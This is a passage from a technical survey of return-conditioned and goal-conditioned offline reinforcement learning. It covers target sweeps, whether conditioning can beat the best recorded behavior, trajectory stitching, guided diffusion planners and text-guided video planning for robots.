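Yang and Zhang train Q-Align DT to respond to higher targets with better actions. During training, they shift all the returns-to-go in the context by a random amount, and the model proposes one action with the shift and one without it. A Q-function estimates the value of both actions. If the action proposed under the higher target has the lower estimated value, training penalizes the difference. They also train the Q-function on actions the model proposes under raised targets, since otherwise its estimates would mostly reflect the behavior policy's usual performance.

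Yang and Zhang proved that, given an extremely high target, the ideal model chooses the action with the highest estimated value, assuming a fixed Q-function and data that cover all actions. Under these assumptions, setting an impossible target is a way to request the best available action, but the quality of the chosen action depends on how accurate the value estimates are.

Q-Align DT's error averaged 9 points over the nine datasets, less than half the decision transformer's. QCS and QT both did worse than a model that always scored 50 would have. On the medium HalfCheetah data, Q-Align DT's error was 12.4. We would expect an error of 12.0 if it matched every target up to its benchmark score of 65.3 and then leveled off, so most of its error there may come from targets it could not reach. RADT, a transformer with extra attention layers for the return, had lower errors than Q-Align DT on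 two of the three Hopper datasets.

Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, instead check each action before the program carries it out. Their model, Doctor, generates candidate actions for several targets near the requested one and picks the candidate whose estimated value is closest to the request. When Pei and colleagues reduced the amount of high-return data, Doctor's achieved returns came closer to the targets than those of other return-conditioned models. The check can't help if no candidate has a value near the target, and Doctor can pick the wrong candidate if its value estimates are poor.

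### Checking a model with a sweep

The direct way to find these faults is to run the model at many targets and plot the achieved return against the requested one. If the model follows its targets, the points lie near the diagonal. The plot should also show how often each return occurs in the data, because a curve that bends near the best recorded return suggests a lack of coverage, while a flat curve suggests that the target has no effect on the model's behavior. A single error figure can hide this difference. It also penalizes returns above the target as much as returns below it, although many users would care only about shortfalls.

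A sweep using Yang and Zhang's procedure takes roughly 3,600 episodes per model on HalfCheetah, because the reference returns span about 12,000 points. Where trial runs are dangerous, as with a car or a medical treatment, a user can still run some checks using only the recorded data. One is to count how often returns near the target occur from similar states. Another is to feed recorded states to the model with different targets and see whether its actions change. These checks can reveal low coverage or a model that ignores the target, but they cannot show what return the model would achieve.

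## Whether conditioning can beat the best behavior in the data

A claim that a return-conditioned model outperforms its training data can mean three things. Suppose a careful and a careless operator each recorded half of the warehouse cart's trips from the same cell. The careful operator averaged a return of 5 and the careless one 1, and the best single trip earned 7. A model that averages 4 beats the *average* of the data, which is 3. One that averages 6 also beats the *best policy* in the data, the careful operator's. To beat the *best trajectory*, a model has to earn more than 7.

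### Beating the average

Russo's theorem guarantees that exact success conditioning does at least as well as the average behavior in the data, and most of the benchmark gains are improvements over that average. For example, the decision transformer's large lead over cloning on the medium-expert datasets came mostly from recovering the better of the two policies that produced the data.

### Beating the best policy

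Key-to-Door, a grid puzzle that Chen and colleagues used, gives stronger evidence. The agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room and ends in a room with a door. It earns a reward for reaching the door only if it picked up the key. The training data came from random actions, which succeed 3.1% of the time.

| Random episodes in training | Decision transformer | Cloning successes only | CQL | Cloning everything |
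|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71.8% | 69.9% | 13.1% | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 94.6% | 95.1% | 13.3% | 1.6% |

Random play generated all of these data, so a success rate of 94.6% beats the best policy in them by a wide margin. It doesn't beat the best trajectory, because every successful episode in the data already earned the full reward.

Selecting good episodes accounts for nearly all of the gain. At a success rate of 3.1%, 10,000 episodes should include about 310 successes, and in each of them the agent took the key and reached the door. When actions have fixed results, a policy that exactly reproduces the successful episodes always succeeds, even if the policy that produced them was bad. Cloning only the successes therefore works as well as the decision transformer. With 1,000 episodes, and so only about 31 successes, both methods' success rates fall to about 70%.

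Brandfonbrener and colleagues found the same similarity in theory. They proved nearly the same guarantees for cloning the best episodes as for return conditioning.

### Averaging out errors

Imitation can also beat the best demonstrator without outcome labels if the demonstrators make different mistakes. Suppose three chess players each choose the right move in two-thirds of positions, and each goes wrong in a different third. In any position, two of the three play the right move. A model that perfectly imitates their pooled games also plays the right move two-thirds of the time, but a program that always plays the model's most probable move is right every time.

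The *temperature* setting controls this. The program raises each move's probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the right move keeps its probability of 67%. At 0.5 it rises to 80%, and at 0.1 to 99.9%. If all three players made the same mistakes in the same positions, a low temperature would only make the program more likely to repeat them.

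Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether a model can beat the best players in its training data. They trained transformers on human chess games, using only players below a rating cap. With a cap of 1000 or 1300, the model played at a rating of about 1500 at a temperature close to zero. With a cap of 1500, it did not clearly exceed its players, which they attribute to less varied errors in the stronger players' games. They also proved that an imitation model sampled at a temperature of 1 cannot beat the best demonstrator, because its expected score is an average of the demonstrators' scores on the same positions.

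A low temperature helps only when the best action is also the model's most probable one. In the A/B example, the behavior policy picks A 90% of the time, but always choosing A succeeds only 20% of the time, compared with 26% for the clone. Conditioning on success first doesn't change the choice, because A still accounts for 69.2% of the successes. In Russo's bandit, however, the better arm accounts for 50.5% of the successes. Conditioning on success and then taking the most probable arm therefore picks the better one every time, whereas conditioning alone closed only 1% of the gap.

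### The best trajectory as a ceiling

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, say that return conditioning cannot outperform the policies that generated its data. Results on Key-to-Door contradict this, but their argument does support a weaker limit, which is the return of the best trajectory in the data. When each action has a fixed result, a perfectly trained model earns exactly its target return if the data contains that return from the current start. The model can therefore match the best return recorded from that start but cannot exceed it.

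To get past the ceiling, a model has to do *stitching*, which means joining parts of different recorded trajectories into a better one that nobody recorded. Suppose the data contain 100 copies of each of these trajectories, with all the reward on the last move:

| Start | Moves | Return |
|---|---|---|
| A | Left to M, then down | 1 |
| A | Right | 2 |
| B | Forward to M, then up | 10 |

The best plan from A is to go left to M and then up, for a return of 10. Dynamic programming finds this plan by working backward. At M, going up earns 10 and going down earns 1, so M is worth 10. Going left from A leads to M, so it is also worth 10, while going right is worth 2.

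A return-conditioned model goes right when given a target of 2, and left and then down when given a target of 1. No episode from A has a return of 10, so the model's output for that target depends on how the network generalizes. The data contain every move of the best plan, but no target return reliably produces that plan.

Surprisingly, a plain behavior clone does better here, provided it sees only the current position. From A it goes left half the time, and at M it goes up half the time because half of the recorded visits to M did. A quarter of its runs therefore earn 10, and its average return from A is 3.75. It stitches by accident, since it can't tell at M where it came from. (Recording the clone's runs would put the missing trajectory into the data, but that requires new episodes.)

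### Shortest paths from random walks

Chen and colleagues' main evidence for stitching is a small experiment on a fixed graph of 20 nodes. They trained a model on 1,000 random walks of ten steps each. Every step before the goal carried a penalty of 1, so the highest possible return from a node corresponds to the shortest path to the goal.

In this experiment, the model predicts the return as well as the action. At each node, it gives probabilities for the possible path lengths, and the program multiplies them by weights that strongly favor short paths. With a ten-step maximum, the weight for a length of three is about 18 times the weight for a length of five. The program picks a return from the adjusted probabilities, and the model predicts an action to match it.

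The generated paths were nearly as short as possible. Many copied a segment of a recorded walk, but 15.8% appeared in no training walk, and Chen and colleagues count these as stitched. A new path isn't necessarily shorter than the best recorded path from the same node, so the model beat the best recorded path at most 15.8% of the time. Chen and colleagues didn't use the preference for short paths in any other experiment, so we can infer little from this result about an ordinary decision transformer.

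The random walks were also an easy case because the walker chose each move without regard to where it came from. Any two segments that meet at a node can therefore occur in one walk, and with enough walks they will. In the A/M/B example, the recorded behavior at M depends on the start, so no recorded trajectory joins the two segments.

### When more data do not help

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used a similar example to prove that return conditioning can fail to stitch even with unlimited data. In their version, every recorded episode from A earns 0, and in half of them the agent goes to M and then makes the wrong move. In every episode from B, the agent goes to M and makes the right move, which earns 1. At A, a target of 1 matches no recorded episode. With a target of 0, the model goes to M half the time, but the target is still 0 there, so it makes the wrong move.

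A user could avoid this by setting the target return to 0 at A and 1 at M, but the model would still reach M only half the time. A model that also conditions on earlier steps, such as a decision transformer, would have no examples matching even the changed target, because no episode in the data that reached M from A went on to earn 1.

The result depends on who collected the data. If one memoryless policy had produced all the episodes, some would go from A through M to the reward, and conditioning on a return of 1 would find them. The failure persists with unlimited data only if the collectors' choices depended on something missing from the current state. Otherwise, the join does occur in the data, but a plan that needs many joins may be extremely rare, which is the problem of return coverage.

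Brandfonbrener and colleagues then tested whether neural networks would stitch anyway by generalizing. Their task was to move a point around a plane with a wall to reach a goal. In the easier dataset, some trajectories went up from the area where the test starts without reaching the goal, and others went from the left side to the goal. RvS, which takes no history as input, did almost as well as dynamic programming. The decision transformer failed completely, because every trajectory in its data that began in the starting area continued to the top.

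In the harder dataset, a third group of trajectories went right from the starting area. RvS then did no better than cloning the best episodes. This suggests that RvS had succeeded on the easier dataset in the same way as the clone at M. Given an unfamiliar target, it followed the usual behavior, which happened to lead to states where the data included a path to the goal. TD3+BC, one of the dynamic programming methods, also struggled on the harder dataset, because it includes a term that keeps it close to the recorded behavior.

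### Unseen pairs of state and goal

Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, treat the failure as one of generalization. Hindsight relabeling pairs a state only with goals that the same trajectory reached later. In the example, A and the upper exit beyond M both appear in the data, but never in the same trajectory. A model asked to go from A to the upper exit has therefore trained on that state and that goal separately, but not together.

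Ghugare and colleagues define the test pairs using the memoryless clone of the pooled data. The clone visits each state as often as the original collectors did on average, yet it can connect states that no single collector connected, as it does in a quarter of its runs from A. They measure:

**combinatorial generalization = success on pairs the clone connects − success on pairs within recorded trajectories**

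A value near zero means the model does as well on new combinations as on old ones. Standard learning theory guarantees good results only on test cases drawn from the same distribution as the training data. More data from the same collectors does not change that distribution, so the guarantee still does not cover pairs that never occur in it.

They also found that most of the test pairs in the D4RL mazes already occur together in the training data, although the benchmark's designers intended these mazes to test stitching. This helps explain how Emmons and colleagues beat dynamic programming in AntMaze with a network that had no mechanism for stitching.

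Ghugare and colleagues therefore built new datasets in which each collector stayed within its own region of the maze, and tested decision transformers and RvS on trips between regions. Both had trouble. Neither ten times as much data (10 million transitions) nor more layers improved the decision transformer much.

Their fix, *temporal data augmentation*, creates the missing pairs. The program first groups similar states by distance. During training, it sometimes picks another state from the same group as a training example's goal, then replaces the goal with a later state from that other state's trajectory. In the example, "left" at A is a correct move for reaching M. M also lies on the trajectory from B, which continues to the upper exit, so the program adds "left" at A as a correct move for reaching the upper exit.

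This improved both RvS and the decision transformer on five of six maze tasks. On four tasks with images as input, it improved RvS on all four and the decision transformer on three. One of the image tasks used returns instead of goals. Two collectors had each picked up one of two keys, for a return of 1, and the models were conditioned on a return of 2 at test time. The weak point is the measure of distance, because two cells on opposite sides of a thin wall have similar coordinates even though reaching one doesn't help in reaching the other.

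### Changing the return labels

Other repairs keep the return but change what the model learns about it. Yamagata and colleagues' Q-learning Decision Transformer (2023) first trains a Q-function, uses it to relabel the returns in the data, and trains a decision transformer on the result. In the example, "left" at A gets a new label of 10, so the data now includes an action at A for a target of 10. This works because the stitching happens when the Q-function is trained, but that training requires the dynamic programming that return conditioning was meant to avoid.

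Wu and colleagues' Elastic Decision Transformer instead changes the length of the history while the model runs, so it can drop unhelpful earlier steps. Every recorded trip that reached M from A then went down. Dropping the earlier steps at M removes the evidence that the cart came from A, so the model can go up, but only if the target at M is 10 and the model has already gone left at A.

Liu and colleagues' method, reinforced return-conditioned supervised learning, resets the target return at every step. Alongside the usual model, it learns the highest return-to-go that the data contain from each state, and it uses this as the target instead of subtracting rewards from the previous one. The random-walk experiment also chose a new return at each node. Liu and colleagues proved that when actions have fixed results, a perfectly trained version does at least as well as ordinary return conditioning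 with any target.

Resetting the target does no better in the A/M/B example. The highest recorded return from A is 2, so the model goes right and never reaches M. If going right had earned only half a point, the target at A would be 1 and the model would go left to M, where the target would rise to 10 and the model would go up. Resetting the target finds a better continuation only where the best recorded trajectory passes through the junction.

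To remove this limit, Liu and colleagues add relabeling passes. Each pass works backward through every trajectory and raises a step's return-to-go if another trajectory did better from the next state:

**new return-to-go = reward + the larger of (highest return-to-go from the next state, this trajectory's own new return-to-go)**

After one pass, "left" at A has a label of 0 + 10 = 10, while "down" at M keeps its label of 1. The model then goes left and up. For episodes of H steps, H − 1 passes are enough to find the best policy that uses only recorded actions, again if actions have fixed results. Liu and colleagues distinguish this from dynamic programming because each pass uses returns from the previous pass instead of optimal values. The distinction is small, since dynamic programming usually computes those optimal values the same way, by repeatedly adding a reward to the best value of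 the next state.

### How much the reset target gains

Liu and colleagues' finite-data guarantee for the version without relabeling requires return coverage for the best recorded return from each state. It is otherwise similar to Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound for ordinary return conditioning, and both improve slowly with more data.

When states rarely repeat, a network cannot look up the highest return, so Liu and colleagues estimate a high quantile, such as the value that 99% of returns fall below. The right quantile depends on how rare good returns are. In a point maze where 10% of the trajectories reached the goal, the model could stitch trajectories together with the 95% quantile but not with the 85% quantile. When only 1% reached the goal, it needed the 99% quantile and failed with the 90% quantile.

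The following scores use the 99% quantile. For RvS, the target return is 90% of the way from a random policy's return to an expert's, the best of the three fixed settings that Liu and colleagues tried.

| Method | Average of nine locomotion datasets | Medium AntMaze (diverse) |
|---|---|---|
| RvS | 58.2 | 0.2 |
| RvS with reset target | 66.9 | 0.5 |
| Decision transformer | 74.7 | 0 |
| Decision transformer with reset target | 76.4 | 3.4 |
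| Reset target plus Q-values | 85.0 | 48.4 |
| QT | 89.8 | 59.3 |

Most of RvS's improvement on locomotion comes from not having to choose a target. With the best of the three fixed targets for each dataset, RvS averages 65.2, which leaves a gain of only 1.7. Without the medium-replay HalfCheetah data, that gain becomes a loss. In the maze, where stitching matters most, a reset target barely helps until Liu and colleagues add Q-values.

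Randomness also limits the method, because the highest recorded return from a state may have come from luck. Resetting the target to that return can lead the policy to take the same gambles as it would if a user set an ambitious target. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that in random environments the policy their method learns can be arbitrarily far from the best one.

### Whether stitching needs dynamic programming

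In the A/M/B example, trajectories meet at exactly the same state, which rarely happens in practice. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) compares an ant crawling on a sheet of paper, which often crosses its own path, with a fly in an empty room, which almost never does. When states have many dimensions, even Q-learning can join trajectories only if its network gives similar states similar values. Some of the stitching that researchers credit to dynamic programming may therefore come from the network.

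To separate the two, Bortkiewicz and colleagues trained agents to carry boxes to target positions on a grid. Some learned values by *temporal difference* learning, the step-by-step form of dynamic programming that Q-learning uses. Others used *Monte Carlo* learning, which fits values to the complete returns that followed each action, without using the estimate for the next state.

In one test, the agents trained on moving boxes between adjacent quarters of the grid and then had to move them to the diagonal quarter. In another, some boxes were already in place during training, but the agents later had to move them all. Monte Carlo agents managed some stitching too, and in the second test their performance often dropped only slightly more than that of temporal difference agents when the task changed. Enlarging the value network helped both kinds of agent, and network size made a bigger difference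 than the learning method.

With more boxes, the diagonal task became hard even for temporal difference learning. An agent might carry one box onward while others were still in the intermediate quarter, producing arrangements that never occurred in training. The agent then had to act well in these unfamiliar states as well as join the two trips.

These results weaken the claim that only dynamic programming can stitch, but they don't show that a return-conditioned transformer can. Bortkiewicz and colleagues' agents collected their own data and chose actions by comparing estimated values, which a decision transformer does not do. In Ghugare and colleagues' mazes, where the decision transformer learned from a fixed dataset, increasing the model's size had no effect on stitching.

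## Planning with guided diffusion models

A decision transformer outputs one action at a time, and the Trajectory Transformer builds its plans from the first step onward. A diffusion planner generates all the steps of a plan together, so the end of the plan can influence its beginning. A user specifies the desired outcome by guiding generation toward plans with a high return, or by fixing the plan's final state.

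### Generating a trajectory from noise

Diffusion models are best known for producing images. During training, a program adds random noise to a recorded example, and a network learns to predict that noise from the corrupted version. The amount of noise varies from almost none to enough to erase the example. To generate something new, the program starts with pure noise, then repeatedly subtracts a small part of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise. After enough rounds, the result resembles the training data but need not match any single example.

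Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) applied this method to trajectories in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*. Their model, Diffuser, treats a trajectory as a grid of numbers in which each column holds the state and action at one time step. In each round, the network adjusts each column using only nearby columns, both earlier and later. A single round can therefore fix only local inconsistencies, such as a warehouse cart that jumps two cells in one move, but over many rounds the corrections spread along the whole plan.

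### One planning cycle

For the simulated robots, Diffuser plans 32 steps ahead and uses 20 rounds of denoising. One cycle works as follows:

1. Observe the current state and fill the grid with random noise.
2. Have the network estimate a slightly cleaner version of the plan.
3. Shift that estimate toward a higher predicted return and add a little fresh noise.
4. Overwrite the first state in the plan with the actual current state.
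5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise remains.
6. Carry out the plan's first action, then return to step 1.

Without step 4, the network could produce a good plan that starts somewhere other than the cart's current position. To impose a goal, the program also overwrites the *last* state after every round. If the cart is at the pillar and has to reach the dock, the first column always contains the pillar's position and the last column the dock's, and the network fills in a route between them. This method doesn't need a return, and one trained network can plan toward many goals. But the length of the grid determines when the cart arrives.

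### Two forms of guidance

In Diffuser, a second network, J, learns to predict the return of a plan from its noisy version. Step 3 then uses this formula:

**guided estimate = μ + α × Σ × ∇J(μ)**

Here μ is the estimate from step 2, Σ is the variance of the noise that the program adds in this round, and α is the guidance weight. The gradient ∇J(μ) gives how fast the predicted return rises as each number in the plan increases. If a planned coordinate is 2, the variance is 0.5, and the predicted return rises by 0.4 per unit, a weight of 1 moves the coordinate to 2.2 and a weight of 0.1 to 2.02.

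The formula comes from the view of planning as inference in Levine's review, which multiplies each trajectory's probability by the exponential of its return. In each round, the possible next versions of the plan form a bell curve around μ. If the return had a constant slope, multiplying this curve by the exponential of the return would move its center by the variance times the slope, which is the formula with α equal to 1. The formula is an approximation because the return's slope varies.

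Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, use the other form, *classifier-free guidance*, in a planner called Decision Diffuser. It has no separate return predictor. The denoising network receives the trajectory's return as a label, but training blanks out the label a quarter of the time, so the network learns to predict noise both with and without it. When planning, the program combines the two predictions:

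**guided noise = ε(x, no label) + ω × [ε(x, y) − ε(x, no label)]**

ε is the network's noise prediction, x the noisy plan, y the label and ω the guidance weight. A weight of 0 ignores the label, 1 gives ordinary conditioning, and larger values exaggerate the label's effect. Ajay and colleagues used weights from 1.2 to 1.8. Notation varies: *Muninn* (2026), which aims to speed up trajectory diffusion, lists a weight of 0.6 for its version of Decision Diffuser, which is 1.6 here.

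With perfect networks, the two forms of guidance are equivalent. Taking logarithms in the conditioning formula, with a whole plan in place of an action, gives:

log P(plan | outcome) − log P(plan) = log P(outcome | plan) − log P(outcome)

Because log P(outcome) is the same for every plan, the slope of log P(outcome | plan) equals the slope of log P(plan | outcome) minus the slope of log P(plan). A separate predictor estimates the slope of log P(outcome | plan) directly. Classifier-free guidance estimates the difference between the other two slopes, using the fact that a noise prediction is proportional to the negative slope of the log probability.

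### States first, then actions

Decision Diffuser generates only states. An *inverse dynamics model*, a small network trained on single transitions, then predicts the action that leads from the current state to the next planned state. Ajay and colleagues chose this design because actions are harder to generate than states. Some actions are discrete, and a robot's joint torques change abruptly from step to step.

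One test of this explanation used a task in which a robot pushes a block. When the actions were smooth changes of position, generating them directly worked about as well as recovering them from states with an inverse dynamics model (87.3% and 87.8% success). When the actions were torques, success fell to 71.8% with direct generation but only to 84.7% with the inverse dynamics model.

The label can also specify a constraint, and the program can combine several constraints by adding their differences:

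**guided noise = ε(x, no label) + ω × the sum over all constraints of [ε(x, constraint) − ε(x, no label)]**

In one experiment, Ajay and colleagues trained Decision Diffuser on trajectories that were each labeled with one of two constraints, ending either inside a circle of radius 1 or outside a circle of radius 0.7. When they conditioned the model on both constraints, 91.3% of the generated trajectories ended in the ring between the circles. In a block-stacking task, Decision Diffuser succeeded 60.4% of the time with a single constraint and 63.8% of the time with combinations of constraints that were absent from the training data.

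The sum is exact only if the constraints are independent once the trajectory is known. Ajay and colleagues found that it also works when the constraints are roughly independent, as long as some trajectory satisfies all of them. Subtracting a difference excludes a behavior, but there is no direct way to specify "either this or that" with this method.

### Results and planning time

Diffuser's best early results came from Maze2D, where a point has to travel through a maze and earns a reward only at the goal. On a scale where a reference expert scores 100, Diffuser averaged 119.5 and implicit Q-learning averaged 47.0. Diffuser received the goal as the fixed last state of its plan, but implicit Q-learning had to find it from the rewards. In a version with a new goal in every episode, implicit Q-learning also received the goal and trained with hindsight relabeling. It averaged 16.9, compared with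 129.4 for Diffuser.

Diffuser's lead nearly disappears in locomotion. It averaged 77.5 over the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, compared with 77.0 for implicit Q-learning and 74.7 for the decision transformer. Ajay and colleagues reported an average of 81.8 for Decision Diffuser. On the medium Hopper data, they list 79.3 for their method and 58.5 for Diffuser, but Janner and colleagues had reported 74.3 for Diffuser, which would reduce Decision Diffuser's lead from 21 points to 5.

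Diffusion planners can also stitch in simple cases. Ajay and colleagues trained Decision Diffuser on 500 trajectories from A to B and 500 from B to C, and it produced nearly straight routes from A through B to C. They present this as an illustration and give no success rate. Diffuser's use of nearby columns may help with such joins, because the columns around a junction need not contain information about where the plan began. The memoryless clone could stitch at M for the same reason.

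These planners are slow because each action requires many passes through the network. With 100 rounds of denoising, Decision Diffuser took 1.26 seconds per action on the Hopper task, or 21 minutes for a 1,000-step episode. Diffuser and Decision Diffuser can both run faster with *warm-starting*, which adds a little noise to the previous plan and denoises that instead of starting from pure noise. This cut Decision Diffuser's time per action to 0.48 seconds with no loss of performance, and to 0.21 seconds with very little. At 0.06 seconds, performance fell by less than 20%.

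### How plans fail

The network learns which states tend to follow one another, but the plans it generates can still break the rules of the environment. If a user requires an eight-move plan to end at a cell 12 moves away, every plan that fits must contain an impossible jump. The inverse dynamics model will still output an action for that jump, although it never trained on such a pair of states. Ajay and colleagues report that contradictory constraints also lead to incoherent behavior. *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that always requesting the highest return in the data could produce unrealistic or unstable plans.

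Plans can also depend on luck, because guidance changes the environment's responses in the plan as well as the actions. In Paster and colleagues' gambling task, guidance would nearly eliminate plans in which the gamble loses but keep those in which it wins, so even a perfect sampler would gamble as often as a return-conditioned model does. Replanning after every step limits the damage when the agent can recover from a single bad outcome, but it can't undo a lost gamble.

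Ajay and colleagues tested the effect of randomness by replacing some of the actions in the block-pushing task with random ones. As the share of random actions rose from 0 to 15%, Decision Diffuser's success rate fell from 84.7% to 41.3%, and that of conservative Q-learning fell from 73.2% to 42.2%. Decision Diffuser lost its lead, but the task became harder for every method, so the test can't show how much of its decline came from overoptimistic planning and how much from the difficulty of controlling a robot that sometimes moves at random.

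A return predictor can also mislead the planner, because its gradient steers toward plans it rates highly even when the rating is wrong. No recorded returns correct the predictor on plans unlike those in the data. The denoising network pulls plans back toward the data, so the result depends on how strongly the predictor is weighted. Janner and colleagues used a guidance weight of 0.1 on most tasks but needed 0.0001 on one Hopper dataset. Ajay and colleagues give predictor error as a reason to prefer classifier-free guidance, but their argument is about Q-functions, and they did not measure the errors. Diffuser's predictor fits recorded returns directly, which avoids some of the instability of Q-learning, but it is still unreliable on unfamiliar plans.

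### Different noise levels and tree search

Diffuser applies the same amount of noise to every step of a plan. *Diffusion Forcing* (Chen, Marti Monso and colleagues, 2024) gives each step its own noise level. During training, these levels are random and independent, and the network predicts each clean step from its noisy version and the steps before it. Noise acts as a partial mask, hiding more of a step as the level rises until pure noise hides it completely. When planning, the program can denoise the near future first and leave the distant future noisy, because the distant future is less certain. It can also sample several possible futures and average the guidance from them, so that a single lucky future has less influence on the next step.

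*Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning* (Yoon, Cho and colleagues, 2025) adds a tree search. The method divides a plan into segments, such as five for a 500-step plan, and builds a tree in which each branch adds a segment. Branches from the same point use different guidance weights. With a weight of zero, the model explores by imitating the data, while a high weight makes it head for the goal. After adding a segment, the program quickly completes the plan by skipping most of the denoising rounds, scores it, and uses the score to update the estimated value of every segment that led to it. The search then favors branches that have scored well or have rarely been tried.

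The table gives success rates (%) for mazes from OGBench, a newer benchmark. "Random search" generates many complete plans with Diffuser at various guidance weights and picks the highest-scoring one. It used about as many denoising steps as the tree search.

| Maze | Diffuser, one plan | Diffuser, random search | Diffusion Forcing | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, medium | 58 | 60 | 65 | 100 |
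| Point, large | 44 | 34 | 74 | 98 |
| Point, giant | 0 | 4 | 50 | 100 |
| Ant, medium | 36 | 48 | 90 | 100 |
| Ant, large | 14 | 20 | 57 | 98 |
| Ant, giant | 0 | 4 | 24 | 94 |

In the giant point maze, the tree search needed both of its main components, denoising earlier segments first and using a range of guidance weights. Its success rate fell to 18% without that denoising order, to 54% with only low weights, and to 74% with only high ones. It stayed at 100% with a set of weights ranging from 0.1 to 100, so a user who can score complete plans doesn't have to find the right weight in advance.

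The search adds planning time. In the large point maze, planning took 65 seconds with five segments. Treating the whole plan as one segment took 11 seconds and succeeded 80% of the time. The near-perfect results also don't carry over to harder tasks. When a robot arm had to move two cubes, the tree search succeeded 22% of the time, or 50% with periodic replanning.

### Guidance or the best of many plans

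A simpler alternative is to generate many plans without guidance and let a *critic*, a network that predicts returns, choose the best. Lu and colleagues compared this with both forms of guidance in a study of more than 6,000 trained models. Their planner generates 50 candidates by default. The table shows average scores, which for the first three benchmarks use the spacing between planned states that worked best for each method.

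| Method | Maze2D | AntMaze | Kitchen | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of many unguided plans | 163.6 | 83.2 | 83.8 | 69.5 |
| Gradient of a return predictor | 127.3 | 71.3 | 62.3 | 62.0 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 93.5 | 57.1 | 88.6 | 67.7 |
| One unguided plan | 58.8 | 68.3 | 64.5 | 60.9 |

Choosing among unguided plans performed best on every benchmark except Kitchen, in which a robot arm carries out a series of household tasks. Lu and colleagues suggest that this depends on the data. The maze datasets contain many near-optimal trajectories, while most of those in Kitchen are poor. A set of 50 samples will almost certainly include a good plan if one in ten is good, but has only about a 5% chance if one in 1,000 is, so guidance then has to make good plans more common. Classifier-free guidance was also at a disadvantage because its target stayed fixed throughout an episode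 while the return still available changed.

A critic can also misrank plans, but it can only choose among those the model learned to generate from the data, whereas a gradient can push a plan away from the data.

These results seem to conflict with those of Yoon and colleagues, where picking the best of many plans hardly helped. The experiments used different mazes and planners, and Yoon and colleagues' random search included guided plans. Lu and colleagues also spaced the planned states several steps apart, so a short plan covers more time. With a spacing of 15 steps, 32 states cover 465 steps. The most likely explanation for the conflict is that picking the best plan helps only when at least one complete plan is good. In the giant mazes, Diffuser almost never produced one, while the tree search could keep a good first segment and try again from there.

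Guidance did slightly better on the robot-hand tasks, where Decision Diffuser averaged 71.2 against 69.5 for Lu and colleagues' planner, but only after Lu and colleagues tried 35 combinations of target return and guidance weight for each task. Choosing among unguided plans avoids that tuning but requires generating more plans for each decision. *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists heavy computation among the weaknesses of existing guided planners, along with a tendency to drift away from the training data.

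Some tasks gain little from planning. A *diffusion policy* uses denoising to generate only the current action, usually with help from a Q-function. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, the best diffusion policy averaged 89.1 on the nine locomotion datasets, while their planner averaged 83.5. The planner scored higher in Kitchen (83.8 against 66.6) and slightly higher in the mazes. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks, since running fast requires little foresight, while reaching a distant goal or finishing several household tasks in a row requires more.

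## Planning by generating video of the desired outcome

Decision Diffuser generates a sequence of states and then infers the actions that connect them. If the states are camera images, the plan is a video. *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniPi, an influential early planner of this kind. Given an image of the scene and a written instruction, UniPi generates a video of a robot following the instruction, and an inverse dynamics model infers the motor commands from the frames.

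The instruction replaces the target return, so nobody has to define a reward. But the instruction produces videos of success only because the training videos show success. In Du and colleagues' simulated videos, a scripted agent demonstrated each task. If the agent had dropped the block in half of the videos labeled "put the block in the bowl", a model that fit the data perfectly would generate a drop half the time.

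### From instruction to motor command

In one simulated task, the instruction is to put a red block to the right of a cyan block. The robot has to pick up a white block, place it in a bowl that colors it red, and then move it next to the cyan one. Errors can enter at every step:

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The camera records the scene. | Something important is out of view, so the video model has to invent it. |
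| 2 | The video model generates a few widely spaced frames. | The robot goes to the wrong block, or the scene changes between frames. |
| 3 | The model fills in the frames between them. | A block jumps, merges with another or moves without contact. |
| 4 | The inverse dynamics model infers joint movements from the frames. | The arm cannot make the movement shown, or the network misreads it. |
| 5 | The robot makes all the movements in order. | A block slips, and the robot continues as if it still held the block. |

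Keeping the video consistent with the real scene matters most. Du and colleagues first tried Diffuser's method of overwriting the first frame with the observed one, but later frames drifted away from the scene. They then trained the model with the observed image as an input, which raised success on placing tasks from 13.2% to 52.4%. Success rose to 59.1% when they also supplied that image alongside every frame and generated widely spaced frames before the rest.

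UniPi also handled new instructions. Du and colleagues trained it on 200,000 videos covering 70% of the possible instructions and tested it on the rest. It succeeded on 60.1% of new placing instructions and 46.1% of those about relative position, while none of the four methods that predicted actions directly exceeded 13.2%. Those methods did poorly even on familiar instructions, so their general weakness may explain part of the gap.

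### Three ways to use predictions of the future

Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, split the planning problem into two factors. Leaving out the robot's joint positions, their formula is:

**P(video, actions | past images, instruction) = P(video | past images, instruction) × P(actions | past images, video)**

UniPi trains a separate network for each factor on the right. DreamZero, by Ye and colleagues, instead trains one network to generate video and actions together. Researchers call such systems *world-action models*, though the survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any model that couples predictions of the world with executable actions.

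Another design predicts the result of a proposed action, and a program searches for an action with a good predicted result. V-JEPA 2 works this way, except that it predicts a compact summary of the next image instead of the image itself. The program uses the goal only to compare candidate actions, and the model does not condition on success, so failed attempts are as useful for training as successful ones.

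### Systems that generate the video first

In *Large Video Planner Enables Generalizable Robot Control*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter video model on about 1.4 million short clips of people and robots handling objects. They removed failed robot attempts, which makes the conditioning on success explicit. They also adjusted the speed of robot clips to match how long a person would take to do the task.

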